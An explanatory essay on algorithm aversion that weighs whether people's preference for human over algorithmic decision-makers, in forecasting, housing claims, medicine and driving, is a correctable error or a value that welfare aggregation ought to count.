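# Algorithm aversion as an error to correct or a value to respect

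## What is in dispute

Algorithm aversion is a preference for a human decision-maker or forecaster over an algorithm, in the strict sense even when the algorithm performs better. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the phrase in 2015 for people's tendency to distrust an algorithm's predictions even after seeing it outperform humans, according to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*. In their laboratory experiment, as described in the research institute bidt's entry *algorithm aversion*, participants estimated how well applicants to an MBA programme would do. Those who had watched the algorithm at work, and so had seen it make a mistake or two, tended to rely on the human expert, although the algorithm forecast considerably better overall. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported the opposite pattern in *Algorithm appreciation*. In six experiments,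 lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Algorithm appreciation has become the general name for preferring an algorithm's judgement to a human's.

These preferences pose a problem for an aggregator, meaning any person, institution or system that combines many people's preferences or welfare into one decision. Suppose an aggregator is deciding how far autonomous systems may act, and many of the people affected say they would rather have a human. It can discount that preference as an error or count it as something those people value. Some of the research terminology already favours the first option. For example, *Why Are We Averse Towards Algorithms?* (Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl, 2020) conceptualises aversion as a biased assessment. Anyone who wants to find out whether the reluctance is an error has to use the word "aversion" without assuming that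 it is.

### Deciding and advising

An algorithm, on the description that Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) give in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, takes in inputs, performs computations or sets priorities, and produces an output such as a prediction, a probability or a recommendation. Whether the output amounts to advice or to a decision depends on what happens next. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, put the contrast plainly to their participants, who had to imagine investing a tenth of their monthly income. In one version "the decision is made for you": the money leaves the bank account automatically and the investor cannot influence the choice. In the other the investor has the final say and may ignore the recommendation. An algorithm decides, then, when its output takes effect without anyone's approval. (An official who signs whatever the screen shows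 is a borderline case, and probably a common one.)

Much of the discussion of algorithm aversion concerns advice. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?*, for instance, defines it as reluctance to accept algorithmic recommendations. Someone who ignores good advice about their own money mostly bears the loss alone, but an institution that hands decisions to an algorithm does so for everyone it serves, including those who would have refused.

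Losing control is also separate from dealing with a machine. In the investment study, the human expert could also take the decision away from the participant. Across all the combinations, the 211 participants averaged 3.75 on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4, showing no statistically detectable preference for either the human or the algorithm. Sunstein and Gaffe similarly caution that a desire for agency explains why people might keep a choice for themselves, but not how they choose between an algorithm and another person. Someone who applies for public housing has no final say whether a person or an algorithm decides, so the loss of the final say can't by itself explain what they dislike about the algorithm.

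### When the preference looks like a mistake

Sunstein and Gaffe distinguish three situations that people call "algorithm aversion". In the first, algorithms generally outperform people at the task, but people still prefer the human. This appears to be a serious mistake, since it is hard to see why anyone would turn down a more accurate way of finding out whether a patient has heart disease. Sunstein and Gaffe say only that it "appears" to be a mistake because there may be a good reason to favour the human in a particular case. In the second, nobody knows whether the algorithm or the human performs better, so the preference might or might not be a mistake. In the third, humans perform better, and people who avoid the algorithm appear to be right.

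Whether an algorithm is "better" depends on whom it is compared with and what goal is measured. Research on bail decisions that Sunstein and Gaffe cite found that algorithms outperform 90 percent of judges, while the top 10 percent of judges outperform the algorithms. A court system as a whole would then do better with the algorithm, but a defendant who came before one of the best judges would do worse with it, assuming those judges could be identified in advance. The goal measured is usually accuracy, and proof that an algorithm is more accurate doesn't show that it provides other things people want from a decision.

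The reasons behind the preference matter. Sunstein and Gaffe's list of causes runs from ignorance of why algorithms perform well to a feeling that certain decisions belong to people, and it would be odd if an aggregator had to treat those two alike. A performance objection rests on a belief, true or false, about how well the algorithm works, and would disappear if it worked well enough, while a principled objection would remain. Simon Friis and James Riley tried to separate the two in a survey of 2,357 American adults, which Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* summarises. Participants rated occupations twice, first with AI as it was and then with an imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply than a human. Public support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%. Resistance that disappeared in the second rating was a performance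 objection. For a few occupations, including clergy and childcare workers, opposition did not change.

Researchers often use "principled" in a narrower, moral sense. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, measured it by agreement with three statements, including that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The broader sense also covers a claimant who has no moral theory and just wants to speak to someone in person, which a more accurate algorithm would not provide.

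### Adding up welfare

A welfare-based aggregator estimates how well off each affected person would be under each option, adds up the estimates for each option and picks the one with the highest total. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) suggests that designers of AI systems might borrow from welfare economics when they combine many people's preferences, but warns that such procedures seem unable to settle deeper questions about standing, measurement and aggregation. The dispute over algorithm aversion is fundamentally about standing, though it concerns whether certain preferences should count, rather than the usual question of whether certain people should.

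An outcome preference is about what results from a decision, such as a flat, a benefit payment or a correct diagnosis. A process preference is about who decides or how, regardless of the result. To find a process preference, researchers can hold the results fixed and see whether any preference remains. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, came close to doing this in Britain. They asked people whether public servants or an AI program should decide claims for Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, at various speeds and error rates. When the program was exactly as fast and accurate as the public servants, answers still averaged 45.4 on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI), a small lean towards humans. The process preference may be smaller still, since some respondents perhaps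 doubted that the program was equally accurate and preferred humans for that reason.

Some formal models leave out preferences about process. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats an AI system as something like a voting rule that selects one outcome based on what stakeholders want, and it assumes that their preferences are "purely over the outcomes". This simplification is sensible for studying how a system should respond to its public, but such a model cannot represent a stakeholder's objection to having an AI system make the selection.

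Putting the complaint back in takes one extra term. Let v be what the algorithm's decision is worth to a person, compared with the decision a human would have made, and let c be the cost to that person of having a machine decide. Then the person's welfare under the algorithm, measured from the human arrangement as zero, is

w = v − c

and the social total is the sum over everyone:

W = Σ(v − c) = Σv − Σc

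Nobody in the dispute denies that Σv counts. They disagree over whether Σc does.

### A town with 100 claimants

In an invented example with invented numbers, 100 people in a town are claiming housing. Either housing officers or an algorithm can judge the claims. Total welfare when the officers judge them is set at 0. The algorithm is more accurate, which raises each claimant's welfare by 3 units. Sixty claimants object to it, and the objection lowers the welfare of each of them by 6 units. Forty of the sixty object only because they wrongly think the algorithm makes more errors than the officers do. The other twenty would object however accurate it was.

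| Claimants | Number | v each | c each | w each | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No objection | 40 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 120 |
| Object from a false belief about errors | 40 | 3 | 6 | −3 | −120 |
| Would object at any accuracy | 20 | 3 | 6 | −3 | −60 |
| All | 100 | | | | −60 |

The gain in accuracy is 300 units and the objections total 360, so the raw total for the algorithm is 300 − 360 = −60, and the officers stay.

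In the example, the algorithm is known to be better, so the claimants can't defend their reluctance by saying that the evidence is inconclusive. The result depends on how strongly people object as well as on how many do. If each of the sixty had lost 5 units because of their objection, the total would have been exactly zero. At 4 units, the algorithm would have been the better choice, even with the same majority against it. Keeping the officers also means that the forty claimants who never minded the algorithm each forgo 3 units because of how other people feel about it.

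The forty with the false belief are complaining about errors, which belong under v. The sum already includes the correct figure there, since the algorithm gives them 3 units more than the officers would. Their 6 units under c are in effect a wrong estimate of v that the town has counted as a second item, which is a reason to remove them. But c might measure distress rather than the strength of a preference, and a claimant who lies awake because a machine will judge her case loses sleep whether or not her belief about the machine is true. The formula does not specify which of these c measures, so an aggregator has to decide.

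### What the town might do

One answer is to look at the 300 and install the algorithm. Andrew Keane Woods, a legal scholar, argues for this view in *Robophobia*, his name for a bias against robots, algorithms and other nonhuman deciders. For Woods, the crucial question about an algorithm is whether it outperforms the methods in use, and the bias harms humans, who get worse decisions on the roads, in the courts and in hospitals. There is a humane case for this position, since the claimants in the town live with the officers' mistakes. Woods accepts that c is not always zero. He grants that favouring human doctors might be a net gain for patients who feel that doctors treat them with dignity and respect, but he cites some recent evidence that algorithms catch illness in underserved groups that doctors miss through unconscious prejudice. In its careful form, the error position holds that the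 second term is mostly bias and that what remains seldom outweighs the first.

The opposing answer is that −60 is the correct total. People care how others treat them as well as what they get, and an aggregator who leaves that out has measured only part of their welfare. Even Sunstein and Gaffe, who study aversion mainly in order to overcome it, allow that the act of choosing can generate welfare "independent of the outcome". Welfare economists have relied on people's preferences largely to avoid ruling on how people ought to live, and *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) notes that this restraint protects pluralism. An official who excludes the wish for a human decider from the total, on the ground that claimants will be better off, gives up that restraint and comes close to paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choice, without consent, for that person's own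 good.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* only partly supports this side, however, because it also stresses that choices reflect adaptation, identity and power as well as welfare. Some preferences are adaptive, meaning that they are shaped by the options people happen to have, and claimants who have only ever dealt with officers may want officers for that reason. Preferences may also change later through habituation, the weakening of an objection through exposure or use. If the 6 units would shrink to 2 after a year with the algorithm, someone has to decide which figure to include in the sum.

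A middle position would leave the forty claimants' mistake out of the sum but still count the twenty claimants' objection as a real drawback. Removing the mistake is enough by itself to favor adopting the algorithm. The political theorist Robert Goodin calls this approach laundering preferences, which means correcting or excluding some preferences before counting them. The usual standard is the informed preference, the one a person would have with the relevant facts and sound reasoning. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) recommends that AI systems align with preferences of roughly this kind where possible.

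Laundering might also remove external preferences, which concern how other people are treated or what they get. Suppose the town polled residents who will never claim housing. Dong and colleagues found that British claimants were on average 5.7 points more averse to the AI program than non-claimants, and that non-claimants overestimated how willing claimants were to accept it. In a poll of everyone, the answers of non-claimants would have outweighed those of the people whose claims were at stake.

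Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024), in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, take a middle position on the related question of how machines should resolve moral dilemmas, such as whose safety a self-driving car should put first. They write that clearly no one wants lay preferences alone to drive policy, but they doubt that policymakers should discard them entirely. Where experts agree and the public is divided, they would probably follow the experts and explain why. Where experts reasonably disagree, a public consensus might settle the matter, provided psychologists first check it for prejudice and bias. Applying this approach to whether a machine should decide at all would first require identifying the experts on that question, and it is unclear who they would be.

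The middle position is attractive, but it depends heavily on being able to tell the forty from the twenty. In the invented town, the division is stipulated. Real claimants just say that they want a person to decide, and may not know which group they are in. Sunstein and Gaffe observe that people may judge, on moral grounds, that humans should make a certain decision because they believe the algorithm will miss some relevant factor. Their objection would then sound principled but give way to better evidence. Conversely, a claimant may complain about error rates because that reason sounds more respectable, and go on objecting after the rates have fallen.

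## The case that the reluctance is an error

The best-known evidence that algorithm aversion is an error comes from experiments that pay people for accurate forecasts and let them choose whose forecasts will earn the money. A claimant who asks for a human decision-maker may have several reasons at once, but this design removes most of them. People who choose the worse forecaster earn less, and it is hard to see what they get in return.

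### Betting on the worse forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 participants in all. In three of them, people who came to a university laboratory used details of real MBA applicants (test scores, interview and essay ratings, work experience and so on) to predict each one's eventual percentile among their classmates. In the other two, online participants estimated how American states ranked by number of departing airline passengers, using facts such as population and the number of major airports. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information.

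In the first MBA experiment, some participants made 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answer after each, some watched the model's forecasts instead, some saw both side by side, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. In the airline experiments, pay depended on a single forecast, which earned a dollar if it was exactly right and 15 cents less for each rank of error.

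Relying on the model was the better choice in every condition. People's errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's in the MBA task and 90 to 97 percent larger in the airline task. In the first experiment, participants would have earned $1.78 on average by relying on the model and $1.38 by relying on themselves.

Yet in all four experiments that varied what people saw, seeing the model perform made them less likely to bet on it. Correlations calculated from the published test statistics, comparing people who had watched both forecasters with those who hadn't seen the model perform, are about 0.38 in the first MBA experiment and 0.15 in the larger airline experiment, where 0 would mean no connection. Even among participants in the larger airline experiment who thought the model was more likely than they were to be perfect, 63% bet on it if they hadn't seen it err, compared with 55%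 if they had. Most of those who watched both forecasters (83%) had seen the model win the practice rounds. They too were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform, although in the smaller airline experiment that difference could easily have been due to chance.

This may be because watching the model make mistakes lowered people's rated confidence in it in all four experiments, while watching a human make larger mistakes lowered their confidence in the human in only one.

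Some of that lost confidence was reasonable. The control group in the larger airline experiment expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it managed 6. (They expected about 17 from themselves and would have managed 2.) People began by overestimating the model, and experience partly corrected them. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes this expectation of perfection as a reason why users treat any error as proof that a system is fundamentally inadequate. Participants who find out that the model is worse than they thought have learned something true, but they make a mistake if they don't also ask whether they are any better themselves.

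Participants rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, which could be a defence of their reluctance to use it. But they received no feedback during the ten paid rounds of the MBA task, so they could not learn from those rounds.

### The wish for a near-perfect answer

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, offered a different explanation, based on nine studies with 4,820 participants. They propose that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, so that each further unit of error bothers them less than the one before. In Chicago Booth's example, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that misses by 2 feels greater than the difference between misses of 10 and 12. Someone with this attitude will gamble for a chance to be exactly right.

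Suppose an algorithm always misses by 4, while a human forecaster is exactly right half the time and misses by 10 the other half. The human's average error is 5, so the algorithm is more accurate on average. Whether a person prefers the algorithm depends on how much worse they consider large errors than small ones.

| Penalty for an error of size e | Algorithm | Human, on average | Lower penalty |
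|---|---|---|---|
| e | 4 | 5 | Algorithm |
| e² | 16 | 50 | Algorithm |
| √e | 2 | 1.58 | Human |

The last row represents diminishing sensitivity. The human's large misses carry a penalty of only 3.16 each, and half the time there is no penalty.

People are less willing to rely on an algorithm when a task is unpredictable, because even the best possible forecast will then seldom be perfect. In experiments that Chicago Booth describes, people became more likely to choose their own predictions over the algorithm's as uncertainty rose, although the algorithm always followed the best available strategy. They did so even when they recognised that the algorithm did better on average.

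Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, tested the idea more directly. Participants could use their own predictions or those of a model, which either always missed by 1 or was exactly right half the time and missed by 2 otherwise. The two versions had the same average error and expected pay, but only 36% of participants used the model that always missed, compared with 51% for the one that was sometimes exactly right. Participants' own practice predictions missed by 1.77 on average, so most of those who turned down either model were giving up money. The preference for exact answers had limits, since 92% of participants in another experiment chose a model that always missed by 1 over one that was exactly right twice in ten tries but missed by 4 or 8 the rest of the time.

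This can't be the whole explanation. In the 2015 airline experiments, participants thought the model more likely than themselves to produce a perfect forecast, and many still bet against it. A representative survey, *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms*, also found no sign of diminishing sensitivity. Its respondents accepted fewer errors from algorithms than from human experts, at least in some domains. They also underestimated how many errors algorithms make in credit scoring and predicting reoffending. Correcting that belief would presumably make people more reluctant to use algorithms, so better information may not always reduce aversion.

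Wanting a near-perfect answer is usually a mistake for a manager who forecasts demand every quarter, because large misses leave the firm with unsold stock and the costs add up. It is sensible in a guessing competition where only the closest entry wins. The issue hardly arises for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether someone qualifies for housing, because the answer is either right or wrong. The more accurate decider gets more of these cases right, so a person who cares only about being right should choose it.

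People may also err by judging the algorithm against their performance goal instead of against their own forecasts. Chicago Booth reports another study in which participants believed that the algorithm would outperform them, but stuck with their own forecasts when they learned that it usually missed their goal. By their own estimate, this choice made them more likely to miss the goal.

### Which causes are mistakes

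Sunstein and Gaffe attribute algorithm aversion to five main causes: ignorance of why algorithms do well, a harsher reaction to their errors than to human ones, a belief that human experts have knowledge that algorithms lack, a desire for agency, and a negative moral or emotional reaction to being judged by an algorithm. An aggregator needs to know which of these are mistakes.

Reluctance that comes from ignorance is the easiest to classify as an error. Algorithms often do well because they avoid ordinary human failings, such as miscalculation, poor recall and judging by whatever comes to mind most easily. They also reduce noise, the scatter in human judgements that ought to agree. A person who doesn't know this may assume, often wrongly, that an experienced official must beat a formula. People can trust an algorithm's record without understanding why it works, and it is a mistake to conclude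 that it works badly because they don't understand it.

The harsher reaction to algorithms' errors is usually a mistake too. A strong reaction would be sound if a design fault made an algorithm wrongly reject a claimant, because the same fault may lead it to reject everyone in the same position, whereas an officer's slip may affect only one file. But the forecasting experiments involved ordinary errors, and the humans made larger errors than the algorithms did.

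Whether human experts have special knowledge is a question of fact, and the general record doesn't favour them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey cite an analysis of 136 studies predicting human health and behaviour, in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average and did better far more often than they did worse. A particular expert may still have information that the algorithm lacks. For example, a housing officer might have heard that morning that a claimant's landlord is about to evict her. An institution could check this by recording each time its officers depart from the algorithm's recommendation and seeing whether the results improve.

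A desire for agency need not involve any mistake. Sunstein and Gaffe's examples include finding one's own way instead of using a navigation app, planning a holiday and picking individual stocks. Someone who enjoys picking stocks and knows that it will probably cost her money is not making a mistake, though many stock-pickers surely underestimate the cost. Moral and emotional reactions, which they illustrate with bail and medical treatment, need not involve a mistake either. If someone would still have such a reaction to an algorithm that performed better, the forecasting experiments provide no reason to dismiss it.

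Two of the five causes are usually mistakes, one is a mistake or not depending on the facts, and two need not be mistakes. An aggregator can't tell from this count how much of the reluctance each cause produces. Finding that out requires measuring beliefs and tastes separately.

### Separating beliefs from tastes

The economist Elia Antoniou tried to do this with a model and an experiment. In the model that Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, adapts from research on gender discrimination, a person judges a piece of work knowing whether a human or an algorithm produced it. She starts with a belief about the average ability of each, μ_H for humans and μ_A for algorithms. She also sees some evidence, s, about the quality of the work itself. Her estimate of its quality is a weighted average of the two:

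estimate = kμ + (1 − k)s

The weight k is the share her prior belief receives. It is large when the evidence is vague and shrinks towards zero as the evidence becomes clear. She then subtracts c, which measures any dislike she has for work from that source, and approves the work if the result isn't negative.

Now let a human and an algorithm produce work with the same evidence of quality. Subtracting her net valuation of the algorithm's work from that of the human's removes the evidence, which is the same in both, and leaves

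aversion = k(μ_H − μ_A) + (c_A − c_H)

The first term is belief-based aversion and the second is preference-based aversion. If she believes humans are better by 10 units, dislikes algorithmic work 2 units more than human work, and gives her prior belief half the weight, her aversion is 5 + 2 = 7. If better evidence reduces that weight to a tenth, her aversion falls to 1 + 2 = 3. With perfect evidence, only the 2 units of preference-based aversion remain. An experimenter can therefore vary how clear the evidence is and see how much aversion remains.

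Antoniou recruited 349 people in Britain in March 2025 and asked each of them to judge whether five answers to economics questions were correct, paying 50 pence for every correct judgement. Some participants got questions with clear mathematical answers, such as how long a government would take to repay a debt, and others got questions that called for judgement, such as whether a rent freeze would ease a housing crisis. Everyone who got the same questions saw the same answers, but Antoniou told some participants that the answers came from human economists, told others that they came from AI chatbots, and told the rest nothing about the source.

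Under the model, belief-based aversion should appear mostly in the judgement questions, and preference-based aversion should appear equally in both sets. Antoniou found neither pattern. The score, which could range from −5 to 5, was the number of answers a participant marked correct minus the number marked incorrect. Human answers scored 0.26 higher than the chatbots' on the judgement questions and 0.12 lower on the mathematical ones, and chance could easily account for both differences.

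This is only weak evidence that people have no aversion. Antoniou calculates that the experiment had only about a 52% chance of detecting a small-to-moderate effect. The payment scheme also makes a preference for humans hard to detect. A participant who dislikes AI still earns 50 pence by marking a chatbot's correct answer as correct, so she has no reason to let her dislike affect her marks.

More importantly for an aggregator, the participants only evaluated answers. Antoniou did not ask them to choose whether a human or an algorithm would decide something for them, and suggests that aversion may matter more in that situation, because people who entrust a decision to an algorithm may regret it if things go badly. Consistent with this, earlier work that Antoniou reviews found that people hesitated to delegate moral decisions to a machine. Someone might accept that a chatbot's answer about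 rent control is correct without wanting it to decide whether she gets a flat.

### What the mistake costs

If much of the reluctance does come from false beliefs or unfair comparisons, acting on it is a mistake. In an experiment, the person who makes that mistake loses a few cents. Woods argues in *Robophobia* that in public life such mistakes lead to deaths, and that they also harm people who don't share the bias.

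In the 1950s, Paul Meehl campaigned for doctors to rely on statistical tables when predicting how patients would behave. Woods observes that 70 years later, doctors still favour their own intuitions. Woods also cites studies in which patients would pay significantly more for a human provider, or preferred one even after hearing that the human was less effective. In a 2018 survey of more than 2,000 patients, 36% said they would agree to robot-assisted surgery, which Woods describes as safer than traditional surgery.

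The harm from this reluctance also falls unequally. Suppose a hospital gives up an algorithm for reading x-rays because its patients generally prefer doctors, even though the algorithm catches illnesses that doctors miss in underserved groups. Patients whom doctors already diagnose well may lose little, so an average satisfaction score would hide the greater loss to those whom doctors overlook. But Woods accepts that badly designed algorithms can make racial inequality worse, and Sunstein and Gaffe cite research on American tax audits in which an algorithm discriminated by race. Whoever chooses between an algorithm and human officials therefore has to compare how that particular algorithm and those officials treat each group.

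Woods's most vivid example is self-driving cars. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, mostly without attracting national attention. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, the governor shut the programme down, but announced no special measures in response to the 1,010 people who died in crashes involving human drivers in the state in 2018. One study Woods cites suggests people would accept self-driving cars only if they were 90 percent safer than human drivers.

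The comparison with Arizona's other road deaths is weaker than it looks. The 1,010 deaths came from all the driving in the state in a year, while the single death came from a company's test fleet, which drove far fewer miles. Judging which was more dangerous requires the number of deaths per mile, and a rate based on a single death would be very uncertain. The car also had a human test driver, who failed to intervene. The governor may have overreacted, but these totals aren't enough to establish it.

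Woods does give figures per mile, using Tesla's report of one accident or "crash-like event" for every 3.34 million miles driven with its semi-autonomous technology engaged, compared with one crash every 492,000 miles for American driving in general, according to official figures. Woods concludes that the Teslas had about a seventh as many crashes per mile. But Tesla has an interest in the result, and its drivers were still in the car and supposed to take over when necessary. Drivers may also engage such systems mainly on easy roads, where everyone crashes less. The figures are several years old and cover a person and a machine driving together, so they are poor evidence about a car that drives itself today. A fair test would compare fully driverless cars with human drivers on the same kinds of road, count crashes in the same way for both, and preferably come from someone other than the manufacturer.

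Waiting until driverless cars are nearly perfect isn't automatically the cautious choice, because if the cars are already safer than human drivers, many people could die in the meantime. Suppose that driverless cars could take over a quarter of American driving at once, and that they would cause 20% fewer deaths per mile. That quarter now accounts for roughly 10,000 of the 40,000 annual deaths, so the cars would save 2,000 lives a year. If we waited ten years for cars that were 90% safer, 20,000 people would die whom the earlier cars would have saved. Apart from the 40,000, these numbers are invented.

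By the same calculation, if the cars caused 20% more deaths per mile, starting early would kill an additional 20,000 people over the decade. The decision therefore depends on good safety figures, and refusing to proceed without them is not a bias against robots. Public reaction also matters, because a few early crashes could lead more governors to do what Arizona's did and delay safer cars later. Woods would call that reaction irrational, and may be right, but a government that wants to save lives still has to take it into account, at least until public opinion of the cars changes.

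### Being wrong about accuracy and being wrong about what matters

The forecasting experiments are good evidence that people misjudge algorithms. It is less clear how much we can learn from them about someone who would rather have a housing officer than a machine decide her claim.

In four of the five experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, the alternative to the model was the participant's own judgement. People tend to think well of their own judgement, and they may enjoy using it. When one version of the MBA task paid out for any forecast within 20 percentiles, participants became more confident in their own forecasts and less likely to use the model, though no less confident in the model. In the remaining experiment, the alternative was a stranger's forecasts. Participants who saw the model err were still less likely to choose it, so the effect isn't only vanity, but participants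 seemed more willing overall to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey infer that aversion may be stronger among those whose forecasts the algorithm threatens to replace. In the town, that would be the housing officers, whose resistance may well be strong but is a different preference from the claimants'. The same three researchers later found, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, that people will use an algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly, which also suggests that control is part of what they want.

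Morewedge (2022) interprets the results of this research as a preference for humans rather than a dislike of algorithms. The distinction doesn't change the town's sum, because a claimant's loss of 6 units from getting a machine counts the same whether she dislikes the machine or misses the officer. But it does affect the remedy, since better information about the algorithm would do little for someone who already thinks it is excellent and prefers dealing with a person.

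The word "error" also implies that people had good reason to know better. According to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, some scholars speak of aversion only when the algorithm is recognisably the better option. Participants who watched the model do better in the practice rounds had clear evidence that it was. Members of the public usually have only the word of the institution that wants to install the algorithm, and they may have reasons to doubt that word that are unrelated to machines.

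Above all, the experiments were designed to make accuracy nearly all that mattered. Participants earned money for correct forecasts and got nothing else from the forecaster, so picking the worse one was a mistake by their own standards (unless making the forecasts themselves was worth more to them than the few cents they lost). A claimant, by contrast, may want both an accurate decision and a chance to explain her situation to someone who can be moved by it. Correcting her false belief about the algorithm's errors wouldn't establish that she was wrong to want to be heard, or how much accuracy she should be willing to give up for it.

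## The case that the reluctance expresses a value

A claimant who accepts that the algorithm is more accurate but still wants a person to judge her case isn't making a mistake about accuracy. To find out how common that attitude is, researchers have told people to assume the algorithm is better and then measured how much of their opposition remains.

### When the machine is better and cheaper

The broadest test of this kind is Friis and Riley's survey in the working paper *Performance or Principle* (2025). Public support for automation rose from 30% to 58% of occupations when participants imagined an AI that was better and cheaper than a human. Each participant read the official titles and descriptions of ten occupations, drawn at random from a list of 940, and rated them. This produced 23,570 ratings, or about 25 per occupation. Participants said both whether AI should assist workers with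 the job's core tasks and whether it should take over those tasks entirely, as Downes, Cranefield and Wu explain in *Morally Repugnant AI?* (2026).

The rise is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't show how many people changed their minds, because an occupation counts as supported once more than half of its raters favor automating it. A job where support rose from 45% to 55% would count, even though nearly half of its raters still objected. The imagined AI was also both better and cheaper, so the savings may have persuaded some participants.

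Friis and Riley used a separate scale to look for objections that better performance would not remove. Participants rated their agreement with seven statements about each job, including "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines" and one saying they would feel betrayed if they found out that AI was doing the work. The average of the seven answers is a moral repugnance score from 1 to 7. Friis and Riley classed an occupation as morally repugnant to automate if the whole 95% confidence interval around its average score lay above 4, the neutral midpoint, as permissible if the whole interval lay below 4, and as ambivalent otherwise. They classed about 12% of occupations as repugnant.

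*Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post about the paper, reports that clergy scored highest, at 5.91, and file clerks lowest, at 2.17. Childcare workers (5.86), marriage and family therapists (5.64), the judges and hearing officers who decide administrative cases (5.62), and athletes (5.52) also scored near the top. Search marketing strategists and transportation planners scored just above file clerks.

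The 12% depends partly on the size of the survey. Suppose individual scores for an occupation have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, an invented but plausible figure. With 25 raters, the confidence interval extends about 0.7 points either side of the average, so an occupation averaging 4.6 is ambivalent and one averaging 4.8 is repugnant. With 100 raters, the interval extends only about 0.35 points either side, and both are repugnant. A larger survey could therefore classify more occupations as repugnant, and more as permissible, without anyone's opinion changing.

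If none of the repugnant occupations had majority support for automation, then about 30% of all occupations were neither repugnant nor acceptable to a majority, even with an AI that was better and cheaper. Friis and Riley conclude that resistance is mostly about performance. That fits the occupations that gained majority support when the AI improved, but it is less clear what people objected to in the 30% that remained in between.

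The score for hearing officers is the most relevant to the town with 100 claimants. Their work includes deciding disputed claims on government programmes, and the average American rater found AI doing that work almost as repugnant as AI clergy. The attitude of the twenty claimants who would object at any level of accuracy therefore isn't eccentric, even if it is unusual in the invented town.

A robot that ran 100 metres in five seconds would not be a better sprinter in the sense that spectators care about, because a race tests what people can do. Something similar may be true of clergy, if the congregation wants to be led by someone who shares its faith. It is hard to say what it would mean for an AI to outperform humans at these jobs, so people who reject one aren't turning down a better service. Adjudication is only partly like this, because a machine could produce the correct decision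 about a flat, but the claimant may also have wanted something from the hearing.

The statement about betrayal is also ambiguous. Someone might feel betrayed mainly because the institution didn't tell them it was using AI, and disclosure would remove that complaint.

The moral line also has economic effects. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* reports in its abstract that the occupations where the public resists AI tend to pay more and employ disproportionate numbers of White and female workers. Friis and Riley warn that this resistance could reinforce economic and racial inequality, though it might partly reduce inequality between men and women. Participants rated jobs, not workers, and childcare, which is near the top of the list, is poorly paid in America, so the pattern doesn't show that the objections are a cover for privilege. But an aggregator that defers to these objections is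 also deciding whose jobs to protect. Moral objections would not protect cashiers and conveyor operators, whose jobs the Harvard Business School AI Institute names as ones where acceptance of AI is already ahead of what AI can do.

Whole occupations may be too broad a unit of analysis. Downes and colleagues interviewed academics and communications professionals about their own use of generative AI, and found that they accepted it for some tasks but not others. One academic would use it to pick out the key points for a lecture but not to write the lecture, because "That wouldn't be my contribution". A marketer would let it make infographics but not pictures of products for sale, where he thought trust was at stake. Some of the interviewees' reasons were practical, such as the tool's lack of local context, and others were ethical, such as dishonesty. The same person often had both kinds of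 reason, and a single rating of "marketing" or "teaching" would not separate them.

### Opposition that no benefit would change

Friis and Riley classified jobs, while *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, classifies opponents of AI. The researchers asked representative samples of Americans about AI applications including AI-generated art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Outright opponents were a minority for every application, ranging from 6% to 44%.

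The opponents then answered questions designed to detect a moral objection. Most opposed the application however large its benefits and however small its risks (consequence insensitivity), thought a little of it was as wrong as a lot (quantity insensitivity), and thought it was wrong everywhere, even in places where people accept it (universalism). If "most" means just over half, these moral opponents made up a little over 3% of the public for the least opposed application and about 22% for the most opposed one. An early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, with fewer studies, reported that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits in three of the four applications it covered, so the pattern may not hold for every use of AI.

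Even small groups like these can matter when an aggregator counts how strongly people object. In the town, the twenty claimants with a principled objection lose a total of 120 units, which equals the total gain of the forty claimants with no objection.

People who objected to one application tended to object to the others. A statistical model that gave each person a single score for their general tendency to moralise AI explained the answers better than a model with separate attitudes to each application. People who opposed AI on moral grounds usually gave practical reasons, which is evidence that the claimant discussed earlier might complain about error rates because that sounds more respectable. Michael Inzlicht, a co-author, describes a colleague who refuses to use AI first because of the water it consumes, then because it makes things up, and finally because the struggle of doing the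 work is the point. He thinks such people are rationalising a gut feeling.

That is one explanation, but a single score per person doesn't establish it. People who care a lot about accountability would object to AI judges, AI doctors and AI benefit officers for the same good reason, so answers about all three would also be correlated. People may also give practical reasons because they expect those to persuade others, just as an atheist might defend a church building by saying it attracts tourists.

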